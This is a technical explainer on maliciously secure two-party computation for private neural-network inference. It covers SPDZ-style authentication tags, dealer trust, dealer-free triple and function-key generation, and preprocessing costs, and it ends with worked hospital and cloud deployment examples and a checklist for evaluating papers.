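In a semi-honest protocol, a party can change a result by sending a false share. Suppose two parties hold 30 and 78 as shares of 7, modulo 101. If the second party sends 81 instead of 78, they open 10, and the first party cannot tell that anything is wrong.

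The usual defence comes from SPDZ, the 2012 protocol by Damgård and colleagues. It uses one random key Δ for the whole computation. Each party holds a share of Δ, so neither knows it. For every secret x, the parties hold shares of x and of its *tag*, the product Δx. A party's share of x and its share of the tag together form an *authenticated share*.

| | First party | Second party | Sum modulo 101 |
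|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Δ | 60 | 79 | 38 |
| Share of x | 30 | 78 | 7 |
| Share of the tag Δx | 50 | 14 | 64 |

Adding the tags of x and y gives the tag of x + y, because Δx + Δy = Δ(x + y). Similarly, multiplying the tag of x by a public number gives the tag of x times that number. To add a public number k to x, one party adds k to its share of x, and each party adds k times its share of Δ to its share of the tag. These are the only operations the parties need after opening d and e in a Beaver multiplication, so if a, b and c have tags, the product also has one.

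Truncation is harder, because cutting the last bits off a tag does not give the tag of the shortened number, so the parties need extra material or an extra protocol. A "maliciously secure" protocol may still tolerate some cheating. For example, MaSTer, a truncation protocol from 2024, allows a cheating party to shift the result by a bounded amount with some chance of escaping detection. Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel (2025) worked out three strategies for using such errors to make a neural network misclassify its input.

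### Catching a changed opening

After opening a value z, each party multiplies z by its share of Δ and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. If z is the true value x, the two differences add up to Δx − Δz = 0. The table compares an honest opening with one in which the second party sends 81.

| | Honest | Second party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Opened value z | 7 | 10 |
| First party computes 50 − 60z | 34 | 56 |
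| Second party computes 14 − 79z | 67 | 32 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 0 | 88 |

The second party changed the value by 3, so it would have to add 3Δ to its result to hide the change. Here 3Δ is 114, or 13 modulo 101, so reporting 45 instead of 32 would make the sum zero. But the second party does not know Δ, and given what it knows, all 101 values are equally likely. Both parties must commit to their results before either reveals one. Otherwise the second party could wait to see the first party's 56 and then answer with 45.

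The parties can check millions of openings at once. When all the opened values z₁, z₂ and so on are fixed, the parties draw random public coefficients ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. If Δ′ is a party's share of the key and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are its shares of the tags, it computes

σ = ρ₁(γ₁ − Δ′z₁) + ρ₂(γ₂ − Δ′z₂) + …

and the parties accept only if their two values of σ add up to zero. A cheat can escape if the coefficients happen to cancel its errors, or if it guesses the right correction. Xue and colleagues put the total probability below 2/p for arithmetic modulo a prime p. For the 61-bit prime they use, that is less than one in a quintillion.

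The coefficients must come last, because a party that knew in advance they would be 2 and 5 could add 5 to the first value and subtract 2 from the second, and the errors would cancel.

The check catches a changed opening whether or not the change would have affected the prediction. A failure therefore reveals nothing about the client's data, unlike a failed check on the final output. When the parties work modulo 2ᵏ, the tags need extra bits for the same reason the sacrifice check does.

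Tags at least double the work of a linear layer, because the parties must run the layer on the tags as well as the values. Xue and colleagues use three independent tags for VIGOR-DFA, so each party stores 32 bytes per number instead of 8. In their model of a BERT-base query, matrix arithmetic takes 2.60 seconds instead of 0.52.

The checks can also add rounds. Wagh's Pika protocols take three rounds against semi-honest parties and four against malicious ones. VIGOR-DFA checks every batch before anything depends on it, which nearly doubles the number of rounds. On a link with a 70-millisecond round trip, Xue and colleagues estimate that a query takes 89.7 seconds, or 50.5 without the checks.

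### What a valid tag does not prove

A tag shows that nobody has changed a number since it was tagged, but not that the number was right to begin with. Suppose the parties receive a triple with a = 5, b = 7 and c = 36, although the product is 35. If c comes with the tag 38 × 36, which is 55 modulo 101, every opening based on this triple passes the check. The parties multiply as usual and get a product that is too large by one, with a valid tag.

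The parties have to trust whoever made the triple or test separately that c = ab, for instance by sacrificing a second triple. They also have to trust whoever made the function key or test separately that it encodes the right threshold.

A tag also does not show that a party supplied an honest input. A model owner can enter weights from a cheaper model, or deliberately biased ones, and the protocol will compute the prediction correctly from them. Xue and colleagues suggest binding the owner to a published commitment to the weights, which the client or an independent authority has approved.

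### Function keys with tags

Function keys create a further gap because evaluating one gives a party a share without a tag. The party can therefore evaluate a valid key and then add an error to the result. Verifiable function secret sharing does not prevent this, since it tests only the key.

Shark's dealer therefore issues authenticated keys as well as authenticated triples. An authenticated key shares the function twice, once with the output β and once with the output Δβ, so the parties' results add up to the value and to its tag. The simplest way is to make a second tree for the tag, which doubles the size of the key. A dealer can also use one tree with room for both outputs.

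Even one tree needs considerably more space for a comparison. A distributed comparison function (DCF) key for 32-bit inputs takes about 540 bytes with a one-bit output. If the output is instead a 64-bit value and a 64-bit tag, each correction word grows from 131 to 258 bits and the key takes 1,064 bytes.

The 37.6 GB of authenticated material mentioned earlier for a BERT-base query, 2.2 times the usual 17.1 GB, comes from Xue and colleagues' model of a dealer-based system in Shark's protocol family, not a measurement of Shark. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumed growth in key size. If the keys stay the same size, the model gives 22.4 seconds per query instead of 43.9, which implies about 17 GB of material. The key sizes above make a factor of two plausible, but a buyer should measure the material a particular system produces.

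The public code for Shark prepares the keys in a separate run on each of the two computing machines. The command for this run does not include the other machine's address, so the keys can match only if both machines draw the same random numbers. Each machine could then presumably compute the other's keys. This is harmless in a benchmark, but a real deployment has to move this step to a separate dealer.

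*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of the authenticated keys. Grotto, a semi-honest scheme from 2023, built comparisons from keys half as large as ordinary DCF keys, but according to *Shark*, nobody knew how to extend it to malicious parties. *LightShark* does so with the kind of tree used in *Half-Tree* (Guo and colleagues). In that tree, the difference between the parties' seeds at any node is a fixed secret times a bit that shows whether the node is on the hidden path. This product has the same form as a tag, which is probably why the tree suits authenticated comparisons.

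LightShark runs 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as Shark and needs 66.7% less communication for BERT-base. This saving is relative to Shark's communication, so it does not apply directly to the 37.6 GB in Xue and colleagues' model.

### Authenticated triples without a dealer

Two parties can make authenticated triples themselves with oblivious transfer (OT) or homomorphic encryption (HE). They need shares of ab, as before, and also shares of the tags Δa, Δb and Δc. Computing each tag also involves cross terms, because each party's share of Δ must be multiplied by the other party's share of the value.

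In SPDZ, the parties encrypt their shares under a joint public key whose decryption key they also share. They multiply the ciphertexts to get encryptions of ab and the tags, then decrypt the results into shares. Each party must prove that its ciphertexts are well formed, since a malformed one could leak data or corrupt the triple. MASCOT (2016) replaced the encryption with oblivious transfer. Overdrive (2018) returned to encryption and made it more efficient. One of its two versions multiplies ciphertexts only by numbers that one party knows, never by other ciphertexts.

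By a simple count, the tags double the communication the OT method needs per triple. With ordinary OT extension, an unauthenticated triple of 64-bit numbers takes 3,072 bytes. The three tags have six cross terms. Because the parties' shares of Δ never change, the parties can run the OTs for the tags once and stretch the resulting strings for all later triples. Each cross term then takes only 64 corrections of 64 bits, or 512 bytes, so the six add another 3,072 bytes. The total is about 6 KB per triple, or 12 KB including a second triple to sacrifice.

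In MASCOT, the parties generate several products for each triple and combine them at random, because a party that cheats in the OTs can learn bits of the other party's shares from whether a later check fails. A dealer that uses seeds sends 32 bytes for each authenticated triple, consisting of one share of c and one share of each tag.

At 12 KB per triple, the BERT-base layer from the earlier example would require sending 928 GB, which takes two hours on a 1 Gbit/s link. FANNG-MPC avoids this by producing matrix and convolution triples directly with HE. Aaraj and colleagues used it to run LeNet and the much larger VGG16, and describe it as the first framework for neural network inference that provides malicious security without requiring an honest majority.

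But its group of dealers makes only the triples. The client and the model owner still have to prepare the garbled circuits for comparisons, the masks for truncation and the random bits for converting between kinds of shares. They need their own OT and encryption software for this, so they still do some of the heavy cryptography themselves.

The software framework *MP-SPDZ* allows a more direct comparison. Its *Getting Started* guide presents it as a benchmark for many security models. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes SecureCROWN, which tests whether small changes to an input could alter a network's classification. SecureCROWN's developers ran the same verification algorithm under semi-honest and malicious two-party protocols, for a digit classifier with layers of 256 neurons.

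| Protocol | Online time | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureCROWN, semi-honest with a dealer | 4.3 s | 113 MB |
| MP-SPDZ, semi-honest | 183 s | 1.26 TB |
| MP-SPDZ, malicious | 586 s | 10.88 TB |

Malicious security made the online phase 3.2 times as long and increased communication by a factor of almost nine. The online times do not reflect most of the burden. Sending the malicious version's 10.88 TB over a 1 Gbit/s link would take about 24 hours, compared with 2.8 hours for the semi-honest version's data. Verification requires more work than a single prediction, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. SecureCROWN predicts that a specialised malicious version could be much more efficient than the general-purpose one, but does not implement it.

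### Certified function keys without a dealer

Authenticated triples do not help two parties make function keys, so the parties need a separate protocol for that. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents one called VeriFSS. It protects against one malicious party and uses neither a dealer nor a trusted chip.

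A VeriFSS key, like an authenticated key from a dealer, produces both the function's value and a tag, which is that value multiplied by a secret global key. To certify a distributed point function (DPF) key, the parties must also check that it is non-zero at exactly one point, the correct one. Each party evaluates its key at every possible input and forms weighted sums of the results. Checking three equations between these sums is enough to identify a point function, except with a very small probability. Mosformer's receivers use a similar test, but a third party makes their keys.

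For each level of the tree, generating a key in VeriFSS takes two rounds and requires each party to send five field elements. A 16-bit key takes 32 rounds and 80 elements per party. At 16 bytes per element, each party sends about 1.3 KB, compared with the 80 KB that Peng and colleagues measured for Xing and colleagues' semi-honest code. The comparison somewhat favors VeriFSS, because its figure is calculated from a formula while the 80 KB is the measured traffic of a prototype.

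Xue and colleagues measured 5.7 milliseconds to generate a 16-bit DPF key and 3.3 milliseconds to certify it. The key is 5.4% larger than a semi-honest one made without a dealer. If the parties certify many keys together, certification adds 1,282 bytes per key. With a 50-millisecond round trip, a session takes 1.15 seconds whether it covers one key or 64, because all the keys share the same rounds.

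Computation time remains a problem for neural networks. At 9 milliseconds per key, the 6.7 million keys for one ResNet-18 query would take about 17 hours without parallel processing, even if every key were only 16 bits wide. Certification covers every possible input, so the work doubles with each extra bit, and a single 32-bit key would take about ten minutes. VeriFSS adds protection against cheating to dealer-free function keys but does not make them suitable for wide comparisons.

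VeriFSS also has one small leak. Xue and colleagues tested it with 1,400 deliberate deviations during key generation, 200 of each of seven types. It rejected every deviation of six types. It rejected 105 of the 200 deviations of the seventh type, exactly those in which the attacked bit of the hidden point was 1. If the protocol continues after such a deviation, the cheating party learns that the bit is 0.

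Because the hidden point is usually a mask, this bit can reveal something about the data. In the earlier ReLU example, where the parties opened 105, a party that knows the last bit of the mask is 0 can conclude that the secret is odd. But the attack fails about half the time, and when it does, the honest party stops before any input has arrived. A party that tried to learn ten random bits this way would escape detection only once in 1,024 attempts.

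### What a malicious dealer can still do

Tags do not protect against the dealer that issues them. Shark's dealer has to know Δ to make the tag Δx, and it also knows every mask. It can therefore give one party the masks, as a dealer in a semi-honest protocol could, or give that party Δ. With Δ, the second party in the earlier example could calculate that it had to add 13 to its result, and its false share would pass the check.

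As in a semi-honest protocol, the dealer can also falsify results without an accomplice, unless the parties test its triples and keys.

| Design | What a malicious dealer can do |
|---|---|
| Sigma | Falsify results alone; read the data with one party's help |
| Shark, and LightShark if a dealer makes its keys | The same, and help one party forge openings |
| Semi-honest helper with malicious parties | Falsify results alone; read the data with one party's help |
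| FANNG-MPC | One dealer can stop the preparation; all of them together can expose the masks |
| SPDZ, MASCOT or Overdrive, run by the computing parties | There is no dealer |
| VeriFSS | There is no dealer, but a computing party can gamble on learning a bit of a mask |

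## Comparing total costs and choosing

A protocol that answers a query in seconds can still handle only 26 queries an hour if a dealer has to send 17 GB of keys for each one. A fair comparison therefore includes both the preprocessing and online phases, measured on the same network, and the assumptions about which parties must not collude. On this basis, a dealer suits servers with fast links, while a client and a model owner on a slow connection do better with protocols based on homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer.

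### Counting both phases

The rule of thumb for running time (computation + rounds × latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth) applies to each phase separately, because the phases may use different machines and network links. Material prepared in advance also takes up storage, equal to the amount for one query times the number of queries prepared.

Ma and colleagues publish enough about FuseFSS to work through the example of a 128-token BERT-base query. They do not list the number of online rounds, but their projected times for two networks imply about 1,116. The table applies the formula to a 1 Gbit/s link with a 0.5-millisecond round trip.

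| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| Waiting for messages | Negligible | 0.6 s |
| Sending data | 109.4 s | 14.3 s |
| Total | 110.5 s | 15.8 s |

FuseFSS's two phases together take 126 seconds. EncFormer, which needs no dealer, also takes 126 seconds (2.1 minutes) on a 1 Gbit/s link. The match is partly coincidence, since EncFormer ran on different hardware and uses a retrained model. FuseFSS answers eight times as fast as EncFormer if the keys are already on the servers, but no faster if the dealer makes and sends them after the request.

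Papers also apply the formula differently. Ma and colleagues add up the data sent in both directions, but many links can send and receive at once, which would halve the 14.3 seconds. They count a full round trip for every round, while other papers count a message's one-way travel time. Their "WAN" has a 4-millisecond round trip and carries 400 megabytes per second. With an 80-millisecond round trip, as on CrypTFlow2's transatlantic link, the rounds alone would take 89 seconds.

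### What published times leave out

*P²RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the documents most similar to a private prompt. Two servers hold shares of the documents and the prompt, and a dealer supplies the random values. The paper does not measure the dealer's performance because the dealer works offline. For a search of 131,072 documents, it reports 0.75 seconds of server time, 35.65 MB of traffic between the servers and 14 round trips.

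The missing part can be estimated from their own figures. At the end of a search, the servers run one comparison per document, using keys from the dealer. The comparison keys that the user sends during the search take 4,224 bytes per step. If the dealer's keys are the same size, fresh keys for the final comparisons would take 554 MB per query, more than 15 times the reported traffic between the servers.

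Ming and colleagues suggest that the owner of the documents could act as the dealer. That would remove the need to find an outside organisation, but the owner could then read a user's prompt with the help of one server.

Ma and colleagues leave out less. They "assume a conceptual dealer for preprocessing", but report the size of the keys and the time taken to generate them, leaving readers to work out the delivery time. The running times in their table of "end-to-end" results cover every layer of the network, but only in the online phase.

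Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined how 62 systems report their results. They classified the reported measurements as end-to-end for 42 systems, online only for 11, and offline or narrower for 9. They then compared every pair of systems on eight points, including the threat model, the phases counted and the network. Only one of the 1,891 pairs matched on all eight.

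That pair, NEXUS and Euston, matched because one paper had reimplemented the other's system. The two papers still differ on whether to count the client's preparation in the total time.

Conflicting conditions were a bigger problem than missing information. Of the 395 pairs that ran a similar type of model, 339 had conflicting conditions, mostly different threat models or degrees of approximation. Das and colleagues also found that better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 papers, but always alongside other changes, such as a simpler model or faster hardware.

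### How many queries an hour

At 1 Gbit/s, the 17.1 GB of material for a BERT-base query takes 137 seconds to arrive. The servers can therefore answer about 26 queries an hour, however fast the online phase is. For LLaMA2-7B, the 256 GB for one pass takes 34 minutes. These figures assume the dealer has a separate link to each server. If both servers' material shares one link, the rates halve.

A dealer can keep working while no queries arrive, so in 24 hours it can deliver material for about 630 BERT-base queries. If all the queries come during an eight-hour working day, the servers can answer 79 an hour, but each server needs 7.2 TB of storage for the material delivered overnight.

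Preparation done in idle time doesn't delay queries as long as average demand stays below the rate of preparation and the stored material covers the peaks. Once the store is empty, queries must wait for new material, and a faster online protocol no longer helps. Preparation also slows down queries in progress if it shares processors or links with the online phase.

Larger models need more key data, which takes longer to send. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to Sigma's published key sizes and extended it to a model with 70 billion parameters. One pass would need about 1.4 TB of keys. Sending them at 9.4 Gbit/s would take 20 minutes, compared with about 115 seconds for the online phase.

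With trusted chips, the online phase could replace key generation as the bottleneck, provided that somebody builds an interface fast enough to move the keys to the host. Peng and colleagues calculate that one KORD engine could make keys for 0.88 ResNet-18 queries per second, enough to keep about ten queries running at once.

### When requests arrive at random

Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*, studied private inference under a stream of requests. They measured Delphi, which has no dealer, using a small embedded computer as the client and a 32-core server. They then simulated 24-hour periods in which requests arrived at random and joined a queue, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

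One ResNet-18 query on a 64 × 64 image took 1,809 seconds offline and 243 seconds online, so the online time was only 12% of the total. The client had to store 41 GB for each prepared query, mostly garbled circuits. Garimella and colleagues gave the client 128 GB, enough for three.

| Average time between requests | Effect on waiting time |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Almost entirely the online phase |
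| 2 hours | Offline work starts to delay answers |
| 70 minutes | Requests start to queue |
| 30 minutes | Every request waits for both phases, and for those ahead of it |

Random requests sometimes come close together, and a few of them can empty a store that holds only three prepared queries. This can happen even if preparing a query takes 30 minutes and requests average one every two hours. A buyer should therefore plan for an average demand well below the maximum rate of preparation.

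Garimella and colleagues had the client create the garbled circuits and the server store them, which reduced the client's storage from 41 to 8 GB. They ran the encrypted computations for all layers in parallel, which cut that step from 17.8 to 2.4 minutes. They also divided the wireless bandwidth to suit the traffic in each direction. Together, these changes made inference 1.8 times as fast and let the system handle up to 2.24 times as many requests.

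The client's storage also affects how the server should divide its cores among queries. With 16 GB of storage, the server should use all its cores to prepare for one query at a time. With 140 GB, it should prepare for 17 queries at once, one per core, which completes a preparation every 627 seconds on average instead of every 939.

*CryptoNite* (2021) had similarly concluded that optimising only the online phase works for single queries, or for "an effective arrival rate of zero".

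More recent measurements in *Interflow* show that stored randomness can run out even within a single query. Cheetah, a two-party system, keeps a limited pool of oblivious transfers and stops to refill it. During one ResNet-50 query, an ordinary processor with a 1.4 GB pool stopped 56 times, which took up 4% of the online time. A small edge device with a 119 MB pool stopped 2,269 times, which took up 21.7% of its online time. Generating the next batch while the current one is in use made the query up to 1.26 times as fast.

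### The routes side by side

The table compares the routes, assuming semi-honest parties. Traffic is the total across all parties for one BERT-base query of 128 tokens, unless stated otherwise. A dash means there is no comparable figure. For two-party routes, the collusion column omits collusion between the two computing parties, which would always let them read everything.

| Route | Who must be trusted | Collusion that exposes data | Main assumption | Offline traffic | Online traffic | Online rounds | Maturity |
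|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dealer with function keys | The dealer | The dealer and either party | Pseudorandom generator | 34 GB | 2.1 GB | About 1,100 | GPU code, tested up to 13 billion parameters |
| Group of dealers, as in FANNG-MPC | At least one of the dealers | All the dealers and either party | HE | – | – | – | Prototype for image classifiers |
| Trusted chips | The chips and their makers | None needed; opening one chip can be enough | Tamper resistance | 0.1 GB (ResNet-18, with KORD) | As with a dealer | As with a dealer | Simulations and board tests |
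| Two parties with HE and OT | Nobody else | None | Ring learning with errors and OT | Little or none | 2 to 6 GB | Over 1,000 | Several systems for BERT-base |
| Two parties with products from a pseudorandom correlation generator | Nobody else | None | Ring-LPN | Small, but slow to expand | – | – | Research code; some related parameters broken |
| Two parties making function keys | Nobody else | None | OT | 45 GB to 2.7 TB (ResNet-18, estimated) | 61 MB (ResNet-18) | 66 (ResNet-18) | Prototype, up to 18 bits |
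| Three computing parties | Any two of the three | Any two of the three | Pseudorandom generator | None | 10.6 GB | – | Working systems, up to 7 billion parameters |

Protection against malicious parties roughly doubles the material from a dealer, and the increase is larger without a dealer or an honest majority.

### A hospital and a model owner

Suppose a hospital wants to classify patient notes with a company's BERT-base model. The connection between them carries 100 Mbit/s with a latency of 80 milliseconds, and they have no third organisation that both trust.

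This rules out a dealer and a third computing party. Trusted chips are not yet a finished product, and the two parties would need hours to make function keys themselves. That leaves homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer. EncFormer, the fastest system in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, takes 8.9 minutes per query on such a connection.

The hospital would lose little by not having a dealer. Over the same connection, the 17.1 GB of keys for each query would take 23 minutes to arrive, so a dealer could support fewer than three queries an hour, while EncFormer can handle almost seven. A dealer would help only if queries were rare and urgent, because FuseFSS could then use keys already in place to return an answer in about four minutes.

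EncFormer takes 8.9 minutes per note but only 4.6 minutes when the latency is 4 milliseconds, so about half of its time is spent waiting for messages. If the hospital can collect ten notes and process them together, the notes share the same rounds of communication. The batch would then take about 48 minutes, instead of 89 minutes for processing the notes one at a time, assuming that computation and traffic grow in proportion to the number of notes.

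The two organisations should therefore choose a system like EncFormer and run it in batches, perhaps overnight. They should also test a system that works entirely under encryption, such as Powerformer, because it needs only one message in each direction. Das and colleagues likewise recommend protocols with few rounds for interactive use over long distances.

These systems assume that both sides follow the protocol, so the contract should require this and allow audits. Patient notes stay sensitive for decades, so the OTs should start from a method that a quantum computer is not expected to break.

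This advice does not extend to large language models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that a system like BumbleBee would generate about 18 GB of traffic per token, which would take 24 minutes over this connection.

### Two cloud servers and a regulated third operator

Suppose two servers in one data centre run BERT-base for many clients, and a regulated company is willing to operate a third machine there, either as a dealer or as a computing party.

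The regulated company should first check who has access to the two servers. If one company administers both, or its staff can access both, it can read all the data whatever the third operator does. In that case, the regulated company should run one of the two servers itself. The rest of this example assumes that the three operators are independent.

The third machine creates the same number of harmful pairs in either role, so the choice depends on speed and on what the company is allowed to do. We assume links of 8 Gbit/s, or one gigabyte per second.

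| | Dealer, using FuseFSS | Three computing parties, using PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer, with material ready | 3.4 s | 44 s |
| Queries an hour | 263, limited by key delivery | 82, one at a time |
| Storage for 100 prepared queries | 1.4 TB per server | None |
| Third machine needed during queries | No | Yes |
| Third machine holds shares of client data | No | Yes |

PUMA's running time was measured on a 5 Gbit/s network and older, different hardware. Across both phases, PUMA sends a little over a third as much data as FuseFSS, so a faster implementation of PUMA could achieve higher throughput than the dealer-based protocol.

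With the software available now, the dealer is the better choice. Suppose average demand is 100 queries an hour, with a peak hour of 400. The dealer can deliver material for 263 queries during that hour, so each server needs to have stored material for the other 137, which takes about 1.9 TB.

The servers must encrypt their connection to each other, because the dealer's machine is in the same building and could otherwise intercept their traffic. The regulator or an independent auditor should check the dealer's random number generator and confirm that the dealer deletes its seeds after delivery.

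If average demand approaches 263 queries an hour, the operators can add links. They can instead switch to three computing parties if the regulated company accepts the larger role.

Neither Sigma, which uses a trusted dealer, nor PUMA, which does not, generates text fast enough for a conversation. Sigma needs about 255 GB of keys per server for each LLaMA2-7B pass, and delivering them would take more than four minutes for each new token. Das and colleagues report that PUMA takes 164 seconds for each token after the first on a 20 Gbit/s network.

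### Checking a paper's claim

1. Find out who generates the correlated randomness. Look for "dealer", "helper", "provider", "initializer" and "preprocessing", because a paper can call its protocol "two-party" and still use a dealer.
2. List the pairs of machines that could expose the data together, and check whether their real operators would be independent.
3. Check whether the system hides the input, the weights or both. If it claims malicious security, check whether that covers the dealer.
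4. Compare the model, input length and accuracy with those of the other system. A speed-up may come from simpler functions or retraining.
5. Look for separate times for generating, sending and loading the offline material. If the paper gives only its size, divide that by the bandwidth.
6. Check whether the traffic is per party or in total, and whether it includes both directions.
7. Multiply the number of rounds by the latency of the network you will use. Do not rely on the labels "LAN" and "WAN".
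8. Check whether the time is for one query or an average over a batch. NEXUS takes 52 seconds per token when it processes 32 queries together, but Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes for a single query.
9. Separate measurements from simulations and projections, and check whether the researchers ran the competing systems themselves or copied their published times.
10. Calculate how many queries an hour the slower phase allows, then how much storage the busiest hour requires.
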